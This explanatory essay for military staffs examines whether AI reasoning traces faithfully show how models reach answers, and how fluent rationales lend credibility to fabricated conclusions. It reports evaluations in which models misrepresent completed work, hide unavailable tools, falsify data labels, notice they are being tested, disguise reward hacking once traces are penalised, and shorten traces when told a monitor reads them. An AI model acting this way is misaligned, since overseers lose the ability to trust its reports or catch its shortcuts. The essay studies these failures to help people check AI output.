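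OpenAI reports that at maximum effort, Sol misrepresented its work in coding tasks four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task needed search and the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to acknowledge this ten times as often as Astra. The published text gives only the ratios, so the fourfold gap could mean 40 per cent against 10 or 4 per cent against 1. The tasks have also changed since GPT-5, so the ratios can't be combined with the 17 and 11 per cent above. OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonest behaviour, and ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses in its own products to discourage such behaviour.

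In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. In response to some follow-up questions, however, it repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's traces mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on the effort setting. Apollo therefore doesn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of how Astra behaves elsewhere.

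A staff can catch false reports of a model's work more easily than most fabrication, because software can record every search, query and calculation the model runs, and a program can check the model's claims against that log. If the model writes that it checked the crossing times but the log contains no query for them, the claim is false. The log can't show whether the model used a query's result properly.

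A staff can also test for the problem by disconnecting the database, asking for estimates that need it, and counting the replies that don't mention the fault. Even if all 60 replies in a test mention the fault, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent.

### What faithfulness means

No log records why a model recommended one crossing site over another. The trace may appear to, but only a faithful trace reflects what determined the answer. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with correctness, and with whether the trace and the answer agree. The three come apart in the river-crossing example:

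| What happens | Faithful? | Sound reasoning? | Trace and answer agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the current at the southern site, writes down the wrong speed and picks the northern site because of it | Yes | No | Yes |
| A remark that the commander likes the northern site tips the choice, while the trace gives an accurate comparison of the banks | No | Yes | Yes |
| The trace concludes in favour of the southern site, and the answer recommends the northern one | Not a full account | Possibly | No |

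A careful reader can find the error in the first row and the mismatch in the third. In the second row, every sentence in the trace is true and supports the recommendation, so rereading it doesn't expose the problem. The northern site may even be the better one. The harm is that the commander mistakes the recommendation for independent advice when it partly repeats the commander's own opinion.

### How a planted hint tests a trace

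Researchers test faithfulness by changing a detail in the prompt that should not affect the answer, then examining both the answer and the reasoning trace. The example below uses invented numbers to show the steps.

1. A staff gives the model a packet describing both crossing sites and asks for a recommendation 200 times. It recommends the northern site 80 times.
2. The staff adds one sentence, that the commander likes the northern site, and runs the packet another 200 times. The model now recommends the northern site 140 times.
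3. The remark changed about 60 recommendations. The other 80 would probably have favoured the northern site anyway. (This assumes that the remark never pushed the model towards the southern site.)
4. Someone reads the 140 traces that favour the northern site and counts those that give the remark as a reason. There are 15.
5. Even if all 15 belong to runs that the remark changed, the traces disclosed its influence in at most 15 of 60 cases, or 25 per cent. At least 45 traces left it out.

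Dividing 15 by all 140 would give 11 per cent and make the model look worse than it is, because a trace need not mention a remark that had no effect. With 200 runs of each version, chance could put the number of changed recommendations anywhere from about 41 to 79, so the upper limit on disclosure is between 19 and 37 per cent.

The staff should also run a version with an added sentence that favours neither site, in case any change to the packet shifts the answers. A trace that mentions the remark only to dismiss it doesn't count as disclosure if the remark still changed the recommendation.

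The method tests only for the influence that someone thought to plant, so a model that always discloses the commander's preference could still fail to disclose a tendency to choose whichever site the packet describes first.

### What the hint experiments found

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) established the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option A. In another, the prompt suggested an answer. Accuracy fell most, by 36 per cent, when the prompt suggested a wrong answer to GPT-3.5. The models' step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned either influence and gave other reasons for the wrong option.

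Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the model's reasoning instead of the prompt. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it or replaced it with filler. If the answer stays the same when the reasoning contains a serious mistake, the model probably wasn't relying on the reasoning. The results varied widely between tasks, and on most of them larger, more capable models relied on their reasoning less. Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with filler text also suggests that factual recall doesn't depend entirely on what the reasoning says.

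Those early studies used ordinary models that wrote out steps on request. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two reasoning models by putting hints in questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Both models usually failed to mention even a hint that presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorised access to a system, which Claude disclosed 41 per cent of the time and R1 19 per cent.

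Further training on hard problems made Claude's traces more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28 per cent on one question set and 20 per cent on another. Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to use the hint in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer. The researchers built these settings to make the shortcut easy, so the figures don't measure how often this behaviour arises in training generally.

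These disclosure rates are low, but non-reasoning models do worse. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for V3. R1's rate is higher than Anthropic's average, probably because the hints and the scoring differed.

Planted hints are artificial, so in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without them by asking pairs of reversed questions. A staff version would be "Is the northern route longer than the southern route?" and, separately, "Is the southern route longer than the northern route?" A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, has contradicted itself. If it does so systematically, the arguments can't be what determined the answers. Among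 non-reasoning models, they found this pattern in 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The rates were lower for the reasoning models, at 0.37 per cent for R1, 0.14 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking.

The two sets of results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are far apart, but the studies measured different things. Arcuschin and colleagues detect only rationalisation that ends in a contradiction, so a model that consistently favours the northern route for an undisclosed reason would pass their test. Anthropic's 25 per cent figure covers only cases in which a hint changed the answer, so it doesn't show that three quarters of Claude's traces were unfaithful in ordinary use.

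### Disclosure in the newest models

OpenAI runs a broader version of the hint test on its current models. A second model, the monitor, reads the trace and judges whether a planted change influenced the answer, and OpenAI checks that judgment against the measured effect. Two of the tests closely resemble the commander's remark. A patient's message proposes a diagnosis in one, and the user suggests an answer to a moral question in the other.

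The newer GPT-5.6 Sol was more open than GPT-5.5 about the influence of the patient's diagnosis, but less open about the user's influence on the moral questions. Sol often stated that the patient had proposed the diagnosis and that the evidence confirmed it. On the moral questions, it tended to discuss the question directly without stating that the user's suggestion had influenced its conclusion, whereas OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 frequently made this influence explicit. Disclosure evidently depends on the subject as well as the model.

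GPT-6 Astra's traces reveal less than Sol's overall. OpenAI attributes most of this gap to Astra's shorter traces, some of which are empty or nearly so. At medium effort, they were much shorter than Sol's. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared traces of similar length. It remained for the patient's diagnosis, which shifted Astra's answers even though the trace gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale".

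But Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. An officer who reads only the recommendation could therefore learn of an influence that the trace leaves out.

When a programming task could be completed only by cheating, Astra tended to describe the workaround as normal tidying of the code, while Sol was more likely to describe it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a reviewer who skims the trace would be more likely to pass a workaround described as tidying.

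OpenAI found that longer traces generally make a model easier to monitor, while Anthropic found that unfaithful traces in its hint experiments were, on average, longer than faithful ones. Both can be true, because raising a model's effort gives it more room to write down what it is doing, but it may also write a long trace on a particular question to justify an answer it got from the hint. So the length of a single trace is a poor guide to its faithfulness.

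### When a model has to write the steps down

The strongest defence of reasoning traces is that tests using hints are too easy. A model can copy an answer from a hint without any working, so it can leave the hint out of its trace and still give that answer. If a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, the model must write those steps out, and a reader can inspect them. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* and found that models could evade the monitor in such tasks only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimisation against the monitor.

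The Astra results support the same distinction. OpenAI asked Astra to identify an official from a nickname and told it to think about anything else. Its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, but its answer was correct. The model needed no written steps to recall the name, and the trace was unrelated to how it did so. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a harder task inside unrelated text.

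The same would apply to staff work. If a model is asked to name an enemy commander, its reasoning trace may play no part in producing the answer, but if it has to work through a movement table with sixty units, the trace probably contains the calculation that produced the result.

Fewer tasks now need written steps, though. OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more than earlier models without written reasoning, including problems it must answer immediately with a number. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI cites, suggest that the length of task Astra can manage that way may have grown about tenfold. Astra can surely subtract 270 vehicles from 400 without writing out the steps. Its mission analyses in MA-Bench scored almost as well with about a sentence of reasoning as with thousands of tokens, but a sentence is too short to document the reasons behind a 2,300-word brief.

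A staff can roughly test whether a model needs its reasoning steps for a given task by asking for only the final figure, at the lowest effort setting, and comparing the accuracy with that of full reasoning. If accuracy drops sharply, the model needs the steps, and they are worth reading. If accuracy holds, the reasoning trace may still be accurate, but the model could have reached the answer without it.

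Even for hard calculations, the defence covers only part of the problem. Suppose a model has to write out every step to work out the crossing times for two sites. A reader can then check the times. But if the times are similar, the model can pick the site the commander prefers without any calculation, so it doesn't have to write that reason in the trace.

### How cleaner reasoning can hide worse conduct

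Penalising cheating found in a model's reasoning trace can backfire, as Google's experience shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the figures, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

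A shortcut here means reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. During the run:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Words in the trace associated with such shortcuts | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with such shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the trace didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

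The model's solutions suggested that cheating had risen by about a quarter, but someone who read only its reasoning would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half.

As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26 per cent rise in telltale features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts. The model would have left 112 shortcuts unmentioned at the start and about 459 of 1,260 by the end, four times as many. A reviewer could still find the other 801 in the traces, only 10 per cent fewer than the original 888. The vocabulary fell by much more than 10 per cent, perhaps because the model discussed each shortcut more briefly.

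In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less often, though there was only one small run of each kind. Nearly two thirds of the shortcuts were still visible in the traces at the end, so monitoring them remained useful.

The incentive is easy to reproduce. Suppose a shortcut always earns one point, an honest attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time, and the developer deducts two points whenever the trace mentions a shortcut:

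Honest attempt = 0.3

Shortcut, mentioned = 1 − 2 = −1

Shortcut, not mentioned = 1

Training now favours the unmentioned shortcut. A larger deduction wouldn't help, because it applies only to what the model says. For honesty to score higher, the developer has to check the work itself. If an inspection finds an unmentioned shortcut with probability *q* and deducts the same two points, the shortcut scores 1 − 2*q* on average, which is less than the honest attempt scores once *q* exceeds 0.35.

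Google gives this result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. The wider concern is that people rely on reasoning traces most when they have little other evidence. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main sign that something has gone wrong.

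Reasoning traces may become less informative even if training puts no direct pressure on them. In tests with traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about its own trace, such as avoiding certain words, 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. This ability grew during Astra's reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the training put no significant direct pressure on the traces, and it is still looking for the cause. A model that can shape its trace on request doesn't necessarily do so unasked, but in one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could lead it to write a disproportionately short trace.

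An alternative is to reward disclosure separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. Training rewards the report only for honesty, so the model isn't penalized for confessing. This removes the incentive for silence shown above, but a confession is still generated text, so a staff would need to compare it with the log.

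Armed forces could create a similar pressure even if they train no models themselves. If a procurement office compares models partly by how orderly their reasoning looks, it will favour models that leave doubts and shortcuts out of their traces as well as models that have fewer of them. The office would do better to score the final products against the documents and logs, and to use the traces only to find problems.

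### What a reader can check

What a trace is worth to an officer depends on how much of it the product displays.

| The reader sees | What the reader can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Arithmetic; facts quoted from the documents; doubts that the answer leaves out; conflicts between the trace and the answer | Influences that the trace doesn't mention; whether the written steps produced the answer |
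| Summary of the trace | The steps that the summary reports, and whether they support the answer | Steps, doubts and rejected options that it leaves out; whether it matches the trace |
| No trace | The answer, its stated reasons and its sources | How the model reached the answer |

A full trace is most useful when it contradicts the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found models that expressed doubt in their traces and then answered confidently, and an officer who reads both can take that doubt into account. But a trace can falsely reassure someone who reads it alone. When its tools failed, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes planned in its trace to be open about the failure, then presented unverified work as complete in its final response.

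Summaries are weakest on this point. If a summary doesn't mention the commander's preference, the reader can't tell whether the trace never mentioned it or the summary dropped it as a minor detail. A hint test on a product that shows only summaries therefore measures what users see and can't establish whether the underlying trace was faithful. A summary can also make the reasoning look more orderly than it was, for example by leaving out three calculations the model abandoned before one gave the expected result.

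Officers who have no reasoning trace can still use two of the best checks. They can look at the log of actions to see whether the model ran the search or calculation it reported. They can also change an irrelevant detail in the packet to see whether it affects the recommendation, although this takes more than one repeat. A model that recommends the northern site 70 per cent of the time will give different recommendations in two runs of the same packet 42 per cent of the time, so one changed recommendation after deleting the commander's remark is very weak evidence that the remark mattered. Detecting a drop from 70 to 40 per cent with 80 per cent power takes about 40 runs of each version, which is reasonable for choosing a brigade's crossing site but excessive for most other questions a staff asks in a day.

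## How a written rationale makes a fabricated conclusion credible

A rationale that played no part in producing an answer can still affect the people who read it. If a model invents an enemy's march speed and adds a paragraph of sensible reasons, an officer may believe the figure more than a bare number. The argument that this makes fabrication more dangerous has three premises and a conclusion:

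1. Readers trust a conclusion more when reasons accompany it.
2. A model can write equally good reasons for a false conclusion.
3. Staff products keep those reasons as though they were the basis of the judgment.
4. A fabricated conclusion can therefore acquire a basis that looks documented.

The argument is only that a written rationale can make a fabricated conclusion credible, so its premises don't have to hold every time. How much a staff should worry depends on how often they hold, and the evidence is far stronger for the first premise than for the third.

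### Whether reasons make readers more trusting

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People who saw an explanation, sources or both were also more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

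Longer explanations have a similar effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people estimated how likely a model's answer was to be right. In one experiment, answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words) or only a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as probable if length mattered as if it didn't.

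The extra words did not help people recognise wrong answers. When a right and a wrong answer were picked at random, participants had more confidence in the right one 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with the bare phrase, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher about 75 to 78 per cent of the time, so they contained useful information about errors that the default explanations did not convey. The models were old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o), but the result is more about how people read explanations than about the models.

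A wrong verdict can mislead people even without reasons attached. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of verdicts with and without reasons. The 589 participants rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, either alone or with reasons, and could then revise their ratings.

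| Headline | Effect of a wrong verdict alone | Further effect of adding reasons |
|---|---|---|
| False | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True | −1.72 | −0.72 |

Rationales made the wrong verdicts more persuasive, but the verdict alone accounts for about 70 per cent of the total shift in both rows. A staff that removed every rationale from its products would therefore still see most of that shift.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. That comparison is weaker because it was not part of their registered plan, and because honest feedback often confirms what a reader already thinks, which leaves less to change. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation, which is a more useful warning for specialists.

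### What people do with a reasoning trace

The explanations in those experiments were short and written for readers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested real reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. High-school graduates judged answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry entrance-exam problems that were too hard for most of them. An officer reading another branch's estimate is in much the same position. The study had five groups of 25 people, and each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones.

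| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper's own figures, people who saw a trace accepted more of the right answers and the same share of the wrong ones, so the trace helped them a little. This doesn't support the abstract's claim that traces increase acceptance of answers regardless of whether they are correct. Each cell also has only about 100 judgments, so chance could easily produce the seven-point gap in the last column between arguments for and against and no explanation.

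More worryingly, when people in the study found a trace helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers, although only half of all the answers were right, and their judgments were correct 56 per cent of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent and judged correctly 67 per cent of the time. People sorted themselves into these groups, so the figures can't show that finding a trace helpful caused the errors. But an officer who finds a trace clear and useful should not take that as evidence that the answer is right.

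In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often readers notice a flaw in the reasoning itself. They showed each of 800 people a picture, a short text and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour described was acceptable. Some of the reasoning contained a planted error.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
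| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers caught about two thirds of the invented details, but they had the picture and text in front of them, and the researchers asked them outright whether the reasoning contained an error. An officer who reads a summary instead of the reports has neither advantage. Confident wording cut the odds of noticing an error by about 40 per cent without changing how much readers trusted the system. Readers missed most omissions, which suggests that few would notice a gap like the one in the MA-Bench brief that cited a paragraph but left out the governments named in it.

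Better-organized reasoning doesn't seem to help readers catch errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats with 50 participants. People preferred reasoning laid out as a plan or a set of subproblems, but found planted errors more easily in plain step-by-step text. With the preferred formats, they also raised more false alarms and showed high trust but little willingness to check. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reported a similar result with 80 people. Reasoning rewritten for users was easier to use and seemed more useful, but readers were not significantly better at judging answers or correcting mistakes. A staff estimate is highly structured, so its format may make a model's reasoning more convincing without making errors easier to see.

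### Whether false conclusions get equally good reasons

A valid argument can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A model that defends a false conclusion must therefore use a false premise, make a bad inference, or rely on a reasonable but uncertain inference that happens to be wrong. The second premise is false if "equally good" means equally sound, but it can still be true if "equally good" means equally convincing to someone who can't check the model's premises.

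Danry and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate several explanations for each of 28 headlines, then selected one honest and one deceptive explanation per headline. The two sets did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. Because the explanations were selected, the result shows that a model can write deceptive explanations that resemble honest ones on these measures, but not that it usually does.

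Readers noticed some bad logic. They believed false headlines less (by 0.35 points) when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid. A stronger reasoning model probably makes fewer logical errors, which would remove one of the few clues available to a reader without access to the sources.

In conversation, models can argue persuasively for either side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The model could move beliefs in both directions, but arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes. Later corrections reversed the harm. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely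 refused to promote them.

This weakens the second premise for current models, but mainly when someone deliberately asks for falsehoods. A logistics officer who asks for a fuel estimate isn't doing that, so the model has no obvious reason to refuse. Telling the model to be accurate also helps less when it lacks the information to recognize that a claim is false.

### When reasons help people catch mistakes

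The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), which treats people as weighing effort against benefit when they choose whether to do a task alone, use an explanation to check the AI's answer, or just accept the answer. On harder tasks, people used the explanations and overrelied on the AI less than when they saw only its prediction. Making the explanations harder to understand increased overreliance, while paying people more for correct answers reduced it.

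These findings fit staff work. An officer can check a row of a movement table in seconds if it shows the unit's start time, speed and arrival, though rebuilding the whole table would take an hour. But three paragraphs on why an enemy commander will probably wait until Friday are no easier to check than the conclusion alone, unless they cite specific reports.

Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves.

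### How much a fluent rationale should count

Suppose a reader is 70 per cent confident that the enemy's reserve needs six hours to reach the crossing. The reader then sees a fluent rationale for that figure. How much the rationale should matter depends on how often false conclusions come with one too:

Odds after reading = odds before × (share of true conclusions with a fluent rationale ÷ share of false conclusions with one)

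If a fluent rationale accompanies 95 per cent of the model's true conclusions and 90 per cent of its false ones:

Odds after reading = (0.70 ÷ 0.30) × (0.95 ÷ 0.90) = 2.33 × 1.06 = 2.46

The rationale should raise the probability by about one point, to 71 per cent (odds of 2.46 to 1). A reader who thinks a rationale is four times likelier to accompany a true conclusion than a false one gets 90 per cent (odds of 9.33 to 1). On almost no evidence, that reader has moved the judgment from "likely" to "very likely" in the terms of Directive 203.

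Of 100 such conclusions, about 94 would come with a fluent rationale, and 27 of those would be false. An overconfident reader would expect about nine of them to be false.

| What the reader learns | Ratio | Confidence, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| There is a fluent rationale, weighed correctly | 1.06 | 71% |
| There is no fluent rationale | 0.5 | 54% |
| There is a fluent rationale, weighed as if the ratio were 4 | 4 | 90% |
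| The same rationale appears again in a briefing, and the reader counts it twice | 16 | 97% |
| The cited report exists and supports the claim | 6 | 93% |

The last row uses an assumed success rate for this check of 90 per cent for true conclusions and 15 per cent for false ones. A successful check justifies slightly more confidence than the overconfident reader gets from fluent prose. A missing or incoherent rationale is more informative than a good one, because it is twice as common with false conclusions as with true ones.

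The ratio of four is only an illustration, but Palod and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how much a second reader's approval should raise confidence in an answer. People who saw a trace accepted right answers 1.4 times as often as wrong ones (75 against 54 per cent), compared with 1.1 times for people who saw only the answer. If a commander is 70 per cent confident in an answer and knows only that a subordinate read the trace and agreed, that confidence should rise to about 76 per cent. If the subordinate agreed after seeing only the answer, it should rise to 72 per cent. Both estimates assume that the subordinate finds the problem as hard as the students in the study found theirs.

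### Military experiments on following AI advice

The participants in these studies were students or members of the public. The research with military subjects concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies, and its opposite, algorithm aversion. Both have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people and were partly caused by failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification. The USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, according to a later paper by Kahn and two colleagues, rejected correct output from the ship's combat system.

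Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, described as either well tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the measure counts switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so a high rate isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

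The later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), tested people closer to those who will do staff work. It gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

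The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but that description made almost no difference to the public sample. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, though some participants may have been confident in their first answer.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The public was surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets' 3.9 per cent also represents only 20 decisions, and cadets have never worked on a brigade staff under pressure.

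These results apply only partly to written reasoning, because the advice in both experiments came without reasons. The cadets could also compare the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide, while an officer reading a rationale may have nothing similar to check it against. But a staff officer usually has more than ten seconds to decide. The cadets' results give hope that officers can learn to resist bad advice, but they don't show whether a page of reasons would have made the advice harder to resist.

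An armed force could test whether a written rationale makes officers more likely to follow wrong advice by giving two groups the same wrong recommendations, one with a rationale and the other without. If the rationale doubled the rate of following wrong advice from 8 to 16 per cent, about 260 judgments per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The test would need more judgments if each officer made several.

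### From the trace to the file

None of these experiments tests the third premise, which concerns how staffs write and keep their products. The premise is plausible because an estimate needs a stated basis, and a model's answer comes with one already written. An officer short of time can paste that rationale in, where it will look like the staff's own reasoning. A careful staff could replace it with sources, so this is a risk rather than an established habit.

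In a hypothetical example, a brigade's intelligence section gives a model a packet of reports and asks how long the enemy's reserve battalion needs to reach the crossing. One report puts the battalion 90 kilometres away, but none gives its speed at night. The model invents a speed of 15 kilometres an hour, when the true speed is 30, and attributes it to an exercise report that doesn't exist.

| Stage | What the text says | What a reviewer sees | Check that would expose the invention |
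|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | No speed given. Perhaps 15 km/h, as an exercise might show. 90 ÷ 15 = 6 hours. | A guess | Reading the trace |
| Model's answer | About six hours, at the 15 km/h observed in the spring exercise. | A source and correct arithmetic | Asking for the exercise report |
| Staff estimate | The reserve needs six hours (90 km at its observed night speed). | The section's own calculation | Asking who observed the speed, and where |
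| Briefing | We have six hours before the reserve arrives. | A number | Tracing the number back to the estimate, then to a report |
| File | The commander accepted a six-hour window (see intelligence estimate). | An approved decision with a reference | Following the reference past the estimate |

The claim looks better supported at almost every stage, although nobody has added any evidence. The answer omits the doubt expressed in the trace, and the estimate omits the word "exercise", which was in the answer. Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal the problem, because the arithmetic is correct (90 divided by 15 is six). If the commander plans to have the bridgehead secure in five hours, the reserve will arrive two hours before the bridgehead is ready.

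An officer who reads the estimate, hears the briefing and later consults the file has encountered the same fabricated claim three times. An officer who was 70 per cent sure of the claim at the start, and treated each encounter as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of four, would end up more than 99 per cent sure.

A later model can also repeat the invented figure from the file. If the staff connects a model to its records and asks about the reserve, the model can accurately cite the intelligence estimate as giving six hours. A test that checks the answer against the documents would pass it, because the invented figure is now in them.

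*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) describes a planned experiment on a closely related problem. Participants will have to revise an early assumption that later answers have reused. They will work with an ordinary chat, a chat that shows raw reasoning, or a linked record of assumptions. The experiment has no results yet.

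### What the record should keep

The rationale in this example gave the reviewer a distance, a speed and a source to test, whereas an answer of only "six hours" would have given them nothing. Asking for the source would have exposed the invention, so defenders of written rationales can cite the example in their favor, and the cost-benefit experiments support them. But somebody has to ask. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people less likely to ask follow-up questions, and Lim and colleagues found that people had little willingness to verify the formats they liked best. Testing a trace also establishes only whether the argument holds, not how the model reached its conclusion, because the trace may leave out what determined the answer.

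The reply therefore supports recording whatever is easiest to test, and a staff has a choice about what that is.

| What the staff records | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's trace | Guesses, doubts and abandoned calculations | Influences the model didn't write down |
| The source of each important claim | Invented reports; claims the source doesn't support | Bad inferences from good sources |
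| Steps that someone has independently reproduced | Wrong arithmetic; inputs nobody else can find | Errors in a source that both used; judgments that can't be calculated |

Showing sources has better experimental support than showing explanations. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, though explanations increased reliance on right answers more. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises earlier experiments showing that citations can also increase trust when the support is weak. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that linked each claim to its evidence moderately lowered 26 participants' trust (by 0.44 standard deviations) but didn't significantly change how much they relied on the model. A study that small could easily miss a modest change, but a staff still shouldn't assume that officers who trust a model less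 will rely on it less.

With an endnote of the kind Directive 206 requires, anyone who tried to retrieve the exercise report would have discovered that it was invented. The simplest way to ensure that someone tries is to have the reviewer copy the supporting words from the source into the record, which is impossible if the source doesn't exist.

Reproducing a step works as a check only if it is done independently. An officer who receives the distance and the speed from the model will get six hours again, but one who receives only the question and the packet will find the distance and discover that there is no speed in it. This takes longer, so it makes sense only for the few figures on which a plan depends.

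The staff should still keep the trace, because in the example it is the only document that shows the speed was a guess. They should label it as generated text and keep it in a log that investigators can consult, rather than use it in the estimate as the basis of the judgment. After checking the sources and noting the missing speed, they would write in the estimate that the reserve is 90 kilometres away, that its night speed is unknown, and that it could arrive in six hours at 15 kilometres an hour or three at 30. The commander would then know to plan for three hours or send someone to find out the speed.
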